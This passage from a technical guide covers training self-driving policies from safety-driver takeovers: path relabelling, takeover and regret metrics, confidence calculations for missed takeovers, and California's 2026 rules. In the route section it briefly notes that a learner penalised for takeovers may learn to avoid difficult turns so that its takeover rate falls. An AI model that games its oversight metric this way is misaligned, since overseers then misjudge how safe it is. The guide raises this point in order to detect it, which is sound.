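1. They make five copies of the recorded path in which the correction starts between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier.
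2. They add the 32 paths that the model itself proposed and 96 random variations of them, in case the takeover was unnecessary or the earlier correction does not fit the road.
3. A separate network scores every path. It has learned to favour paths close to those in ordinary driving and in human driving after takeovers. It has also learned to mark down the recorded path if a takeover falls within its six seconds.
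4. If the best path scores clearly higher than the recorded one, it becomes the new target. This can happen only in the six seconds before a takeover.
5. The part of the model that plans and selects paths trains on the new targets, while the rest stays unchanged.

This method handles late takeovers more flexibly than marking a fixed number of steps as bad. It gives the learner a better target if one is available and otherwise keeps the recorded path. In one comparison, the method replaced 34% of the targets in the steps before takeovers. A looser rule replaced 78% and produced a slightly worse driver.

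The test used scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers. Of 587 valid scenes, the original model passed 70.9% and a model that simply copied the recordings passed 75.3%. The full method passed 81.6%, or 63 more scenes than the original. In scenes where another vehicle cut in, the copying model did slightly worse than the original, passing 84.9% compared with 86.9%, while the full method passed 92.7%.

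Ren and colleagues did not test the retrained model on a road. In the reconstructions, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the car does, so a driver who would have braked for the car does not. The result also depended on the settings, with the success rate falling to 75.9% when three earlier copies of each correction were used instead of five. The improvement over plain copying is probably real, but its size could be quite different on the road.

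The cars also saved a recording only when somebody took over, so missed takeovers left nothing to learn from.

For a small team with one car, offline retraining between sessions is probably better once the car goes faster than a person can run. The team can repeat its stage 3 test laps with each new version before using it anywhere else.

### What to measure

A team needs at least the takeover rate, the human time, the violations during training and the success rate without help.

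The takeover rate depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a car drives 20 kilometres in an hour and the driver takes over ten times, for six seconds each. The rate is then ten takeovers an hour, one every two kilometres, or 1.7% of the driving time. If the driver starts handing back after three seconds, the percentage halves and the other two figures stay the same. A team should report the number of takeovers as well as the share of steps.

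Human time includes time spent watching. In that hour, the driver steered for one minute but had to pay attention for all 60. With a second operator aboard, the hour took 120 minutes of human time, plus any time people spent reviewing the video afterwards.

Violations during training measure the harm done while learning, and success without help measures what the training achieved. Li and colleagues keep the two apart in their simulator results, which also show why a team should count crashes and completed trips separately:

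| Policy | Crashes in training | Crashes per test attempt | Reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | 0.12 | 0% |
| HG-DAgger | 56 | 2.10 | 30% |
| IWR | 49 | 4.00 | 70% |
| PVP | 34 | 0.65 | 80% |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |

Crash counts alone are not enough to judge a policy, since the cloned policy crashed least but never reached its destination. IWR succeeded in 70% of attempts despite averaging four crashes per attempt, because an attempt with crashes still counted as a success if the vehicle reached its destination. On a real vehicle, the driver would have prevented most of those crashes, and nearly all of the attempts would have failed under the stage 5 rule.

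### Why the takeover rate fell

A team will usually notice first that the takeover rate is falling. This may be because the learner has improved, the driver has become more tolerant, or the route has become easier, and the team needs to check each explanation separately.

To judge the learner, testers can repeat the test laps from stage 3 on the same route, with the noise and training switched off, and take measurements that do not depend on the driver's judgement, such as the distance to the edge of the lane. If the car also keeps a steadier line and brakes hard less often, the learner has probably improved.

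To check whether the driver's standard for taking over has changed, the team can save an early version of the learner and let it drive part of a later session without telling the driver which version is in control. If that version needed 12 takeovers an hour in the first week and the same driver now takes over only seven times an hour on the same route, the driver has become more tolerant or less attentive. The team should run this test on the closed track, with a version that the driver has already handled safely. The driver may recognise the old version by its habits, so it also helps to compare how far the car had drifted at each takeover. If the average has risen from 30 centimetres in the first week to 50 now, the driver is waiting longer to take over.

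**The route.** Count takeovers separately for each kind of place. In this invented example, the car passes 200 places in each week:

| | Junctions | Takeovers there | Straight sections | Takeovers there | Total takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 2 | 22 |
| Week 5 | 50 | 10 | 150 | 3 | 13 |

The total number of takeovers has fallen by 41%, but the car still needs help at one junction in five and on one straight section in 50. The total fell because the car drove through fewer junctions. This can happen unintentionally, for instance if a learner that is penalized for takeovers has started to avoid difficult turns.

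A fall in the takeover rate can have more than one cause. If the early version originally needed 12 takeovers an hour but needs 7 today, and the current version needs 3.5, the rate has fallen by 8.5 in total. The change in the driver accounts for 5 of that, and the learner's improvement for 3.5. Comparing the two versions on the same day, with the same driver and route, is therefore more informative than comparing this week's rate with last month's.

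### Reference laps for baseline regret

To measure baseline regret, the team has to run the baseline separately. If the baseline is a program, the team can do this in a simulator at any time. A safety driver's takeovers can't replace this run, because they come mostly from places where the learner was in trouble.

The driver therefore has to drive some reference laps on the same route at a similar time of day. These will not line up step by step with the learning controller's laps, because the faster car is soon further along the road. It is easier to divide the route into sections and compare the reward in each.

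Suppose the average rewards on the driver's reference laps are 10, 8 and 10 for three sections, and the learner earns 9, 9 and 7. The shortfalls are 1, 0 and 3, so the regret is 4.

Some of this is due to chance. If another lap by the driver earns 9.5, 8.5 and 10, the driver's regret against their own average is 0.5. Only the learner's regret above that level is a sign of worse driving. A few reference laps in each new condition should be enough to estimate the level roughly, and it makes sense to record them in stage 1, when the driver is already producing demonstrations.

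The reward has to come from the same logged quantities on both drives. Methods like PVP have no task reward, so their users would need to choose one for the comparison, such as progress along the route minus a penalty for hard braking.

### How many takeovers are enough

The requirement of 300 errors in stage 2 comes from a short calculation. If a driver misses a needed takeover with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of catching n in a row is

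(1 − p)ⁿ

A driver who misses at least 1% of needed takeovers has at most a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of getting through 300 of them without a miss. If the test shows no misses in 300 needed takeovers, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n needed takeovers with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n.

| Missed takeovers | Needed takeovers to support a miss rate below 1% |
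|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

To support a miss rate below 0.1% with no misses, the team needs about 3,000.

The team has to choose the row in advance. If it plans for 300, sees a miss and then decides to continue to 473, it gets a second chance that the calculation does not include. Starting again from zero after every miss is worse, because even a careless driver will eventually catch 300 in a row. A restart is reasonable if the team has found and fixed the cause of the miss, such as a shift that was too long. The team should then report the failed test along with the successful one.

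Only needed takeovers count toward the 300, because otherwise a cautious driver could get there in a few days by taking over when nothing was wrong. The software has a count of the deliberate steering errors, but in ordinary driving somebody has to go through the recordings to find missed errors.

Collecting needed takeovers from ordinary driving is also slow. If the learner needs help twice an hour, collecting 300 takes 150 hours. Once it needs help only once in five hours, collecting 300 takes 1,500 hours, and by then the results from the early weeks may no longer reflect how attentive the driver is. Repeating a smaller test with deliberate errors every few weeks would at least detect a large decline in attention.

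The same formula applies to a car's successes. The four-legged robot passed all 20 trials in each of its tests, which supports a failure rate below about 14%. That is promising for a robot following someone across a car park, but it would be far too high a limit for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

### Official rules and what disengagement reports can show

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are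 safe. Remote drivers and assistants need permits or training.

By the formula above, 50,000 crash-free miles would support the conclusion that the crash rate is below about one in 17,000 miles. The mileage requirement therefore cannot show that a good system is as safe as a careful human, although it can expose a bad one.

Britain has relied on a code of practice for trials. The code asks for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready and able to resume control.

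For years, companies testing in California filed annual disengagement reports, which counted the times their automated systems stopped driving or the test driver took over. According to the California DMV's summary, which does not mention disengagement reports, the new reporting requirements focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with collisions and miles travelled. The law firm Covington's guide, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), adds that reporting requirements depend on the manufacturer's type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver.

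A disengagement count can show where a company's cars have trouble, and whether the number is falling on similar roads with similar instructions to drivers. It is a poor way to compare companies, because one that tests in a city centre with cautious drivers may report ten times as many disengagements per mile as one that tests on motorways, and still have the better system. A company can also lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes the testing more dangerous.

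Like any log of takeovers, the count also leaves out cases where someone should have taken over but didn't. Hard braking is a more useful measure here because the car can detect it whether or not anyone intervened, although it misses failures to brake when needed.
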